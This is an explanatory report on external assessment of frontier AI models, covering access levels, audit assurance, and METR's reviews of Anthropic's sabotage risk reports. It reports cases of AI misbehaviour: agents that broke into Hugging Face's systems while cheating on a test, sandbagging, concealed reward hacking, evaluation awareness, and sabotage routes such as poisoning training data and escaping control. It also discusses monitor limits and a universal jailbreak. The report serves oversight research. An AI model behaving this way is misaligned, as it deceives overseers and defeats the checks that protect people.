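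Outside assessment still requires readers to trust the assessor, and often the developer's choice of what the assessor may reveal. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR non-public information and then approved which parts of it could be made public. Anderljung and colleagues warn that badly designed scrutiny creates a false sense of security, citing Enron, the energy company whose outside auditors failed to uncover and report its fraud. Signing off on false accounts does more harm than leaving them unsigned, because people act on the auditor's signature.

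### Missing expertise and classified knowledge

Heron's developer employs people who understand AI models, but judging a biological risk also takes people who understand pathogens and the groups that might want to use them. AISI says that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about particular routes to harm and the people who might pursue them, and governments keep much of that information secret.

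Thurnherr and colleagues say that a large share of the work on biological evaluations needs no security clearance, because evaluators can measure how well a model gives practical guidance and troubleshooting without using classified information. They acknowledge that some evaluations do need classified data and that private companies can't work with the most sensitive material at all. Heron's troubleshooting test can be done without classified information. Such information would matter more for choosing the threshold. An intelligence agency might know, for instance, that a particular group already has skilled virologists but lacks something else that Heron could supply.

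A company can buy ordinary expertise by hiring a biosecurity specialist or paying one to write questions. The specialist's financial tie to the company matters less when the job is to supply knowledge rather than pass judgement. Classified knowledge calls for a government assessor, or for government staff working with private specialists. Thurnherr and colleagues list that joint arrangement among the options and note that it requires more coordination. The arrangement is attractive because much of the technical skill is in private companies, and governments find it hard to hire people who have it.

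An assessor who works with several developers can compare their safeguards and notice a weakness they share, which no single developer could do alone. Brundage and colleagues count this among the benefits of outside audits, since an auditor could also pass on one company's solutions to another company that still needed them.

### What an outsider needs

Hiring an outsider cures none of these defects automatically. Anderljung and colleagues set out six conditions for effective scrutiny, whose initials spell ASPIRE:

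- Access to the model, including versions that the public never sees, and to information about its development and use.
- A searching attitude, so that assessors try to break the model and look for unknown capabilities instead of working through a fixed list.
- Proportionality, with closer scrutiny for models that are more capable, more novel or likely to affect more people.
- Independence, which requires the developer to give up some control over who does the work, what they examine and what happens to the results.
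- Resources, meaning enough time, money and computing power.
- Expertise, both in AI and in the particular risk.

Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them, and a developer that knows a test in advance could similarly tune a model to pass it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore thought that assessors should have a searching attitude and work more like scientists than auditors. Among other things, they proposed setting several teams against each other and rewarding those that found flaws.

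An assessor's independence depends on who makes particular decisions, as well as on money. A developer that decides who gets access can block the whole examination, even if it never sees a draft of the report. One that sets the scope can exclude awkward questions. In November 2026, Mother Jones made a similar complaint about OpenAI's agreements, which give different assessors very different amounts of time and access.

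The list draws mostly on failures in other industries, because in 2023 there had been little outside scrutiny of frontier models to learn from. One of its recommendations already looks hard to apply. Anderljung and colleagues wanted at least six months of external scrutiny or red-teaming before each release, and noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 had gone through six months of evaluation. If major frontier models now appear about every 110 days, as Gomez and colleagues report, a six-month examination would often end after the model's successor was ready. Assessors would have to start during training or carry much of their work over from one model to the next.

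### What insiders do better

Developers have a good case for doing most of the assessment themselves. An engineer on Heron knows which earlier version behaved oddly and why the team changed the classifier. She can rerun a test tonight, and if she finds something alarming, her manager can stop the training run before an outside assessor has access. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that speed can outweigh other considerations. They say that if serious harm may be close and nobody has a good test for it, whoever can build one fastest should do so.

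Outside assessors start at a large disadvantage to a developer's own staff. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Mother Jones, the three outside researchers who investigated initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, and six in total. OpenAI's staff had no such limit. The researchers had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

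The same incident shows why developers can't leave safety to a final inspection by somebody else. Apollo Research says that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. That seems right but incomplete, because every extra person who can reach Heron's weights or its most dangerous test results is another possible source of a leak.

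These are strong reasons for the developer to assess its model first and continuously, but they don't make its results more believable or remove its conflict of interest. The engineers who can immediately stop a training run work for the company that would lose money from stopping it.

### Routine or selective?

Both the Frontier Model Forum and Brundage and colleagues think outside assessment should complement rather than replace a developer's internal work. They disagree about when it should happen and who should decide.

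The Forum recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" and considers it most valuable when a model is near or past a capability threshold, or when the developer is relying on a new type of safeguard. For a model far below the thresholds, a limited check of the developer's own tests may be enough. Developers choose the timing and depth based on what is likely to produce useful results. The Forum is selective because few organisations can do the work well, it takes time and money, and the assessors must be able to protect the information they see.

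Brundage and colleagues want every frontier system to have at least a basic audit, the lowest of their four levels of assurance, and the leading companies to move soon to the next level. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, since auditors who looked only at a safe flagship product would learn little about a riskier model that only employees use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* already works somewhat like this, because it covers companies rather than single models and METR designed it to be repeated periodically, regardless of release dates.

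Supporters of universal audits favor them partly because of competition. If only the careful companies pay for audits, they bear a cost that their rivals avoid, and the public remains exposed to risks from the developers who declined. A selective system can address this only if someone other than the developers chooses whom to audit.

The invented numbers partly support the Forum. Suppose a weak model has a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe and the two tests have the same error rates as before. Out of 1,000 such models, the outside test would catch 4 unsafe ones that the internal test had missed and fail about 49 safe ones. That is roughly 12 false alarms for each unsafe model caught, compared with about one when the starting risk is 10 per cent, so it makes sense to send scarce assessors to the riskiest models.

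But under the Forum's approach, the developer judges which models those are, using its own tests. Suppose that Heron's team had put less effort into elicitation and the model had scored 30 instead of 46. Heron would have seemed well below the threshold of 50, and the team would have had little reason to bring in outside assessors. Selective assessment can therefore fail in exactly the cases where the internal assessment has failed. A developer may also give assessors less access than it promised. thezvi argues that OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

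The largest developers already use external assessment fairly regularly. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4, and that for GPT-5 it arranged external tests in areas such as autonomy, deception and offensive hacking. It describes them as a supplement to its own evaluations. But such oversight is voluntary, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes.

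A workable compromise would probably combine routine light checks with deep testing of selected models. In a light check, assessors would ask whether the developer had good grounds for calling a model low-risk, for example by looking at how hard the team had tried to raise the model's score. This is close to what Anderljung and colleagues meant by proportionality, except that they would have regulators choose the level of scrutiny, predicting a new model's capabilities from earlier ones and adjusting as results came in. Even light checks need competent people, and there may not yet be enough of them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" if the number of auditors grows faster than their quality.

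## What do external assessors do?

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) sorts external assessment by purpose. Assessors can confirm the developer's own work, test its safety claims by different methods (the Forum calls this robustness), or supply skills and staff that the developer lacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) has a different but roughly corresponding list: independent evaluations, methodology reviews, and probing by subject-matter experts.

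| What the assessor does | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the developer's tests | Confirmation | No separate category |
| Reviews the developer's methods | Confirmation | Methodology review |
| Reviews the whole argument for safety | Confirmation | Partly covered by methodology review |
| Tests the model by its own methods | Robustness | Independent evaluation |
| Attacks the safeguards | Robustness | Red teaming, which OpenAI counts separately |
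| Contributes specialist knowledge | Supplementation | Expert probing |
| Examines how the company works | Outside the report's scope | Not on the list |

### Confirming the developer's work

The simplest way to confirm a result is to run the test again. Assessors rarely have the time or money to repeat every test, so they usually pick results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. Heron's score of 46 per cent, against a threshold of 50, is an obvious choice. The assessors would need the same version of Heron, the exact questions and prompts, the scoring guide, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. They would follow the written procedure, score the answers themselves and try to explain any difference between their figure and the developer's.

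When external assessors rerun a developer's test, their score may differ from the developer's. The difference might come from a bug in the developer's code or a scoring guide that favours long answers. A small difference alone is no reason to suspect a mistake, because frontier models don't answer the same way every time. Assessors also often have difficulty getting a near-identical model and complete documentation for the rerun.

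In a methodology review, reviewers check whether a test measures the right thing by reading its documents rather than testing the model. They ask whether the questions capture an ability that leads to harm, which kinds of user and stages of work the test leaves out, and whether the scoring and statistics are sound. They may recommend extra scenarios to fill gaps. The Frontier Model Forum thinks such reviews are most useful early, while the developer can still change the design. Reviewers who read only the design won't notice mistakes in how the test was carried out.

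OpenAI commissioned a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published. Anyone can retrain such a model, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could make gpt-oss dangerously capable in biology or hacking. Its staff retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, then tested the result. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat this experiment, so outside assessors depended on OpenAI to run it. OpenAI shared its method and test outputs with them over several weeks, and they recommended changes. It adopted some of these and published its reasons for rejecting others.

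Reviewers can also examine the argument that leads from the evidence to the decision to release. They write down each claim, the evidence for it, the assumptions that connect the two, and the conditions under which the claim would stop being true. Then they look for faults in the reasoning. For example, Heron's developer might conclude that nobody has misused an earlier version because its logs show no misuse, even though the logs could have failed to record it. Other common faults are selective use of favourable results and too much confidence that attackers will lack skill.

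An argument review produces a written opinion on which steps of the argument hold and whether the conclusion follows. Because the reviewers work from documents, they see how the safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they work in practice. They are also unlikely to discover a new way around Heron's classifier by reading about it. IEC 31010's checks on assumptions and methods largely overlap with this kind of review.

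### Testing the claims by other methods

In an open-ended evaluation, the assessor decides what to measure and how. The developer provides the model, sometimes including a version with little safety training, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities. The assessor sets tasks, tries to get the model to perform as well as possible, and reports the results. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside organisations early versions and let biology and cybersecurity testers work both with and without the safeguards. It also showed several assessors the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Reading this can expose sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly because it detects that it is being tested.

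METR, one of those assessors, used an AI reviewer to search GPT-5's reasoning, found many cases of cheating, and judged that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). But the reasoning is good evidence only if training didn't teach the model to make its reasoning look innocent, and an outsider can't easily learn that from the finished model. METR therefore also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that its results weren't misleading. Even assessors who bring their own tests may have to rely on the developer's statements to interpret the results.

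A high score in an open-ended evaluation shows that the model can do the task, but a low score may only mean that the assessor didn't draw out the model's full ability. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results show much beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford added that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to systems of several agents, since more things can change the outcome. Assessors also lack common technical standards, so when two of them disagree about a model, it can be hard to tell whether they measured the same thing.

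Adversarial testers have the narrower job of trying to make the safeguards fail. They need the model with the same safeguards customers will encounter, the policy on what it may and may not answer, and preferably a list of known weaknesses so they don't waste time rediscovering them. They first decide which kinds of attacker to imitate. If the developer sells Heron only to vetted laboratories, the main worry is a skilled attacker who prepares carefully. If anyone can use it, the testers also have to imitate patient amateurs. They record which attacks succeed and how much the model's answers would have helped the attacker. The developer then fixes the weaknesses, and the testers try again.

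A successful attack is strong evidence of a weakness, but a failed one proves less. Even if all 200 attempts on Heron had failed, the true success rate for attempts of that kind could plausibly have been 1.5 per cent, since at that rate all 200 would still fail about one time in twenty. The result would also not be evidence about methods the testers hadn't thought of. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the most dangerous methods may be discovered only after release, when many more people are trying.

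### Supplying expertise

Specialists who supplement a developer's work can write test questions or, as in OpenAI's expert probing, use the model themselves. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to use a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, including harmful ones. The experts made up their own biological scenarios and worked through them from start to finish with the model. They then scored how much its guidance would help someone like themselves, compared with a novice. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model would bring a motivated novice materially closer to doing the work competently. It reported the exercise in both system cards.

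Experts can notice things that a fixed set of questions misses, such as whether an answer is specific enough to follow in a laboratory. But no novice takes part, and a virologist who reads a vague answer may fill in the gaps without noticing and so overrate it. She may also have forgotten how much a beginner gains from learning where to start. An uplift study with real novices would measure this directly, but it takes much longer. The experts advise the developer, which decides how much weight to give their scores.

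### Examining the company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, and they call judging a company from one component an "abstraction error". Auditors would start from the company's claims and policies, request records of its decisions and computing use, interview staff, and look for inconsistencies among these sources. They would then publish a conclusion and the conditions it depends on. The conclusion would lapse automatically when those conditions no longer held.

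External assessors need criteria for judging the company, and few exist yet. They also have to consider that people may mislead them. Brundage and colleagues think auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest of their four levels of assurance, which isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

In the autumn of 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the investigation took 11 weeks and drew on interviews, informal staff polls and benchmark scores. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The benchmark scores suggested that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. These figures measure different things, but the gap between them is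 a good reason not to rely on interviews and polls alone.

### Producing facts and judging them

An assessor can produce a fact, such as Heron's score on a new test, or judge whether the known facts support the conclusion that Heron is safe. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck, who works at Redwood Research, calls these activities fact generation and evidence analysis. He finds it odd that writers on AI auditing, including Brundage and colleagues, so often treat them as one activity. The Frontier Model Forum also combines them by classing both replication, which produces a new number, and argument review, which produces an opinion, as confirmation.

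Buck argues that generating facts and analysing evidence may suit different organisations. The skills seem very different, since someone good at breaking into computer systems may have no talent for weighing a long argument. He also suspects that when AI risks are most serious, outsiders will generate only a small share of the relevant facts, and the company will report the rest. The people who judge the overall risk would then be several steps removed from any single test, and would gain little from having the testers as colleagues. He sees no particular reason, for example, for security testing to happen in the same organisation as the overall assessment.

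Another argument for separation is that an organisation may find it hard to mark down evidence from its own tests. But Buck's case seems stronger for security testing than for tests of what models can do. METR does both testing and review, and its measurements of Claude models have informed its reviews of Anthropic's arguments, even though it didn't make the measurements for that purpose. People who run such tests also know from experience how a score can mislead. A body that only judges evidence would need to get that knowledge elsewhere.

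### Publishing a conclusion without the evidence

Assessors who judge evidence often also read material that the company won't publish and tell everyone else what they concluded. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult and expects to find a better name. He applies the term when a conclusion relies on facts that the published report leaves out. If an assessor writes that Heron's safeguards stopped 197 of 200 attacks, readers must trust that the number is true, but they can decide for themselves what it means. They must also trust the assessor's judgement if it writes only that the safeguards look adequate based on private evidence.

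Buck classes METR's and AISI's tests of dangerous capabilities as work in which the assessor keeps some of its own material secret, presumably because a developer could train its next model on published test questions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the product of the 11-week investigation, is an extreme case of a conclusion published without its evidence. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying the details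 are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

That defence is reasonable, but the public has no way to find out whether other experts would have interpreted the redacted evidence differently. METR reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

An assessor must also decide how to treat missing evidence. If it makes its best guess, companies benefit from withholding bad news. If it assumes the worst, its ratings may be inaccurate, and company insiders can dismiss them. Buck gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a project that rates developers. It initially gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible.

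### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

A review from October 2025 shows in detail how outsiders judge a developer's argument. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. They meant harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The models were Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The Anthropic team considered nine routes to such an outcome, such as putting hidden weaknesses into code, poisoning the training data of later models, and escaping from the company's control. They also made three general claims that counted against every route:

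- Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks, especially ones that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed about ten weeks of questions and revisions. Anthropic gave METR the full report, a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR could also talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors (the systems that watch for misbehaviour) but concluded that its data didn't match the behaviours they were meant to detect.

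METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. For example, it asked whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability, and whether there was any known reason for the model's written reasoning to look misleadingly innocent. Anthropic answered, but METR couldn't publish the answers. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It had interviewed one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

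Anthropic first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, but this answer turned out to be doubtful. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down a bad intention may learn to stop writing it down while keeping the intention. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR got this correction by asking a specific question and following it up, without running any test.

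METR judged each claim separately and graded the reasoning behind it. A "significant" issue was one that cast real doubt on a claim but didn't change the main conclusion.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's position | METR's view of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks | Agreed | Sufficient |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Mostly agreed | Significant issue |
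| It is unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals | Mostly agreed | Significant issue |
| Each of the nine routes adds little risk | Agreed | Sufficient, but with information missing on two routes |
| The risk from Opus 4 is very low overall | Agreed | Significant issue |
| The argument also covers Opus 4.1 | Agreed | Sufficient |

The main disagreement was about how hard it would be for a model to hide its goals. Anthropic reasoned that a deceptive Opus 4 would have revealed its goals somewhere, because it wasn't capable enough to make an effective plan for hiding them without written reasoning. METR replied that hiding might not need a plan, because training could have made the model habitually leave out bad motives. In particular, the model may have earned rewards by cheating on its training tasks, and Anthropic trained against the cheating it caught. A model could learn from this to cheat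 more discreetly.

The same objection weakened the evidence about the model's goals, which relied heavily on Anthropic's alignment tests. If Opus 4 could recognise a test without writing that it had, it could behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. This problem is called evaluation awareness, and METR thought Anthropic was too confident in ruling it out. METR was also unimpressed by trials in which auditors had found flaws that researchers planted in models. Those flaws were broad and easy to trigger, so finding them was weak evidence that Anthropic would catch a rare or subtle one.

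METR's other significant objection was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of the actions involved in two of the nine routes, sabotaging safety research and poisoning training data. That difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and METR thought current models could conceivably manage such sabotage if there were none.

METR still agreed that the overall risk was low, because Opus 4's abilities were limited and experience with earlier models was reassuring. Those reasons will weaken as models become more capable, so an objection that barely affected the conclusion about Opus 4 could matter a great deal for a later model.

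To address these gaps, METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents, so that a report of finding nothing concerning would be more credible. It also recommended testing monitors on deliberately misaligned models or already identified incidents, and measuring how well models can tell a test from real use. METR further suggested avoiding unnecessary training pressure on the model's reasoning, removing discussions of scheming from the training data, and predicting a model's performance in advance so that surprises would be easier to notice. Some of its advice had an effect before publication. An earlier version of the review contained 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version contained 3 significant and 9 minor ones.

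In its review, METR relied on Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, but couldn't directly verify them. It also had to take most of the company's other answers on trust, so a developer intent on deceiving METR could probably have succeeded. Readers had some protection against selective redaction because Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts. METR reported that the cuts were reasonable and that the public report marked each one, and it identified those that affected its assessment.

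### The reviews of 2026

The following March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic showed METR five passages it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time it disagreed mainly about Anthropic's alignment tests, because it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened their results. METR also cited some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, which suggested there might be more.

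METR's review in May was much harsher. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6, that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) found the survey's sample too small and its answer options too coarse, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that AI could contribute to the danger by substantially speeding up AI research long before it automated the work completely. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

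METR's confidence in March had likewise depended partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. In both cases, some of the evidence for Anthropic's conclusion existed only because the company had already released the model, so a reviewer advising on the release would not have had it. Reviews can also fall behind the models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic's argument nor METR's assessment applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

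METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the earlier reviews, METR had mostly questioned Anthropic's reasons while accepting its conclusions. A dispute over whether a model has crossed a threshold could have more practical effect, because developers use thresholds to decide when they need to do more.

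## How much access do assessors need, and how much do they get?

METR could review Anthropic's reasoning because Anthropic agreed to show it unpublished material. Most assessors see much less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what assessors can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how long they have. A developer can allow a lot of one and little of the others. For example, an assessor might get Heron's training records but only three days to read them.

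An assessor with too little access may miss a dangerous ability or, without the time to recheck a surprising result, report one that isn't there. The table lists the main kinds of access, each with a question about Heron that an outsider couldn't answer without that access.

| Kind of access | What it includes | A question that requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only (black-box) | Sending Heron questions and reading its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning | How well does Heron answer questions its developer has never seen? |
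| A version without safeguards | The same, but with no refusal training or classifiers | Did Heron fail a task because it couldn't do it or because it refused? |
| Partial internals (grey-box) | Seeing the probability of each possible next word; training Heron further on the assessor's own data | Would a little extra training on virology push Heron past its threshold? |
| Full internals (white-box) | Viewing and changing Heron's internal calculations as it runs | Does Heron behave differently when researchers suppress its internal signs of recognising a test? |
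| Documents and staff | Training records, internal test results, decision records, interviews | Did the managers who approved Heron know how close its score was to the threshold? |
| Time before release | Days or weeks with a near-final version | Can a patient attacker beat the safeguards, and can outsiders find out before the launch? |

### Access to the model

Black-box access is the easiest to provide because it doesn't give the assessor access to the model's weights. Assessors can use it to find many dangerous abilities and some ways around the safeguards. But nobody can try every possible prompt, so the result depends on which ones the assessor thinks of. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers, such as an odd phrase, that make a model misbehave.

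They also count access to a version without safeguards as black-box access, since the assessor still sees only the model's inputs and outputs. If Heron's classifier blocked 60 of 100 troubleshooting questions, the score on the whole set would be a poor measure of Heron's knowledge.

Grey-box access makes rare behaviour much easier to measure. Suppose Heron gives the dangerous answer to a yes-or-no question one time in a thousand. An assessor who asks 200 times has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing that answer (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82), and would need about 100,000 attempts to estimate the rate with a typical error of 10 per cent. If the assessor can see the probability Heron assigns to each answer, a single query is enough. The benefit is smaller for long answers, because Heron could word the same dangerous protocol in many ways, and the probability of any one wording reveals little about the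 probability of getting the protocol at all.

Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the assessor's own data. This gives assessors a better idea of the most the model could do. It is especially useful when customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that external assessors of general-purpose AI (GPAI) should have more than black-box access. They compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. A model's behaviour varies with the setting, so tests of its outputs sample only a small part of what it might do. Someone who can inspect its internal calculations might find a harmful ability that no test prompt brought out. Assessors could do this without a copy of the weights by running their analyses on the developer's servers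 and receiving the results, an arrangement they call "de facto white-box" access.

Their argument is stronger for hidden abilities than for overall risk. They acknowledge that the same model can behave very differently in different applications, so an assessor who found a dangerous ability in Heron would still have to work out how easily a customer could use it. The evidence also comes mostly from models whose weights are public. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators hadn't tried white-box methods on a closed model. Access to full internals would plausibly change some conclusions about a model like Heron, but nobody had yet shown how many.

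### Documents and staff

Charnock and colleagues list four things a developer can tell assessors about, in varying detail: the training data, the settings and tools the model will run with, the internal tests, and the safeguards. For internal tests, the minimum is a yes-or-no statement. OpenAI once gave METR such a statement, confirming that METR's findings didn't contradict its own. A fuller account would describe the test methods and margins of error, and the fullest would include complete reports and transcripts. An assessor could use the transcripts behind Heron's score of 46 to see whether Heron lacked the knowledge or just formatted its answers in a way the scoring program couldn't read.

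Documents also help assessors decide what to test. If they know which dangerous topics Heron's training data covered, they can concentrate on those. But reading the material takes time, and Charnock and colleagues point out that extra information is less useful to an assessor who has only a few days.

Interviews with employees can reveal things that nobody wrote down. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, explained their value in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio: "They help you find your blind spots." An engineer might mention in passing that an earlier version of Heron behaved oddly, and the assessor could then ask for records it hadn't known existed.

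### Time before release

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days (four working weeks) as appropriate for most model evaluations. AEF-1, a voluntary standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, also says an independent evaluation often needs that long. In one to three weeks, testers can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but Charnock and colleagues say testers usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat those that went wrong.

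In practice, assessors often get much less. Apollo Research and AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model and reduced the scope of its assessment. NPR reports that SecureBio then received four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. He expects the problem to get worse.

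Short tests are particularly risky when the developer is still changing the safeguards. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 and found a universal jailbreak (a technique that gets round a model's safeguards across many different requests) after six hours of expert work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed the final version blocked every serious jailbreak on record. But AISI couldn't properly test that final version. The fix may well have worked, as Transformer accepts, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

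A longer test doesn't automatically solve this, because the model may change so much in 20 business days that the assessor has examined something different from what customers get. The assessor could spend most of the time on a near-final version and keep a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final one.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts of access into three levels:

- Access Level 1 provides black-box access, including versions without safeguards, along with basic information. It might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
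- Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and a detailed description of the developer's tests. It might suit a model with significantly greater capabilities.
- Access Level 3 adds full internals, complete internal test reports and more time. It might suit a model whose release depends on the assessors' results.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can clearly provide Level 2 access, because it is unlikely to create significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably deal with any that remain. But even Level 1, the lowest level, includes at least 20 business days, and SecureBio had only four days with Astra. They had to rely on public information about past access, so some assessors may have had better terms than anyone disclosed.

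### How much confidence each level of audit supports

Brundage and colleagues take the perspective of someone reading an audit and ask how much the auditor had to accept on trust. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) cover the whole company as well as the model.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Black-box access to several versions; the model's reasoning; limited internal information; company statements | Our tests found no evidence of this dangerous ability | Abilities that take skilled elicitation to reveal; gaps between policy and practice |
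| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; safety documents; decision records; samples of logs; interviews across the company | We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; extensive continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything of concern | The company has made no large training run that we don't know about | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
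| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company has kept to an agreed limit, even if it tried to evade it | Entirely new methods of evasion; hardware compromised before it reached the company |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that a few weeks of testing found no sign that Heron reliably helps novices with weapons, but it would largely have to trust the company's account of how Heron was trained. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the internal tests and check that it had examined the same version of Heron that customers use. It would also read the record of the release decision and interview the people who made the decision.

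A higher level means more confidence in the conclusion, whether that conclusion is favourable or not. An AAL-2 audit could establish quite firmly that Heron's safeguards are poor.

Brundage and colleagues want every frontier system to receive a basic audit, AAL-1, and set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that this group could include, for example, companies that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, and that the two higher levels would cost several million dollars a year.

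In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice and counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits to reach it. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in standard methods and in protecting secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible in 2027 after significant investment.

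METR's later 11-week investigation at Anthropic came closer to AAL-2, but it examined only research speed. An AAL-2 audit would also cover how the company makes its safety decisions.

### Embedded evaluators

Developers promised much deeper access in September 2026, after a series of incidents that included the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

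An embedded evaluator can see models that the public can't. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives an example from METR's investigation (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Including Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9, and makes it hard to argue that, apart from one jump, AI was progressing no faster than before. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that.

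Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. The first evaluators were to come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. CNBC (2026) reports that they will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

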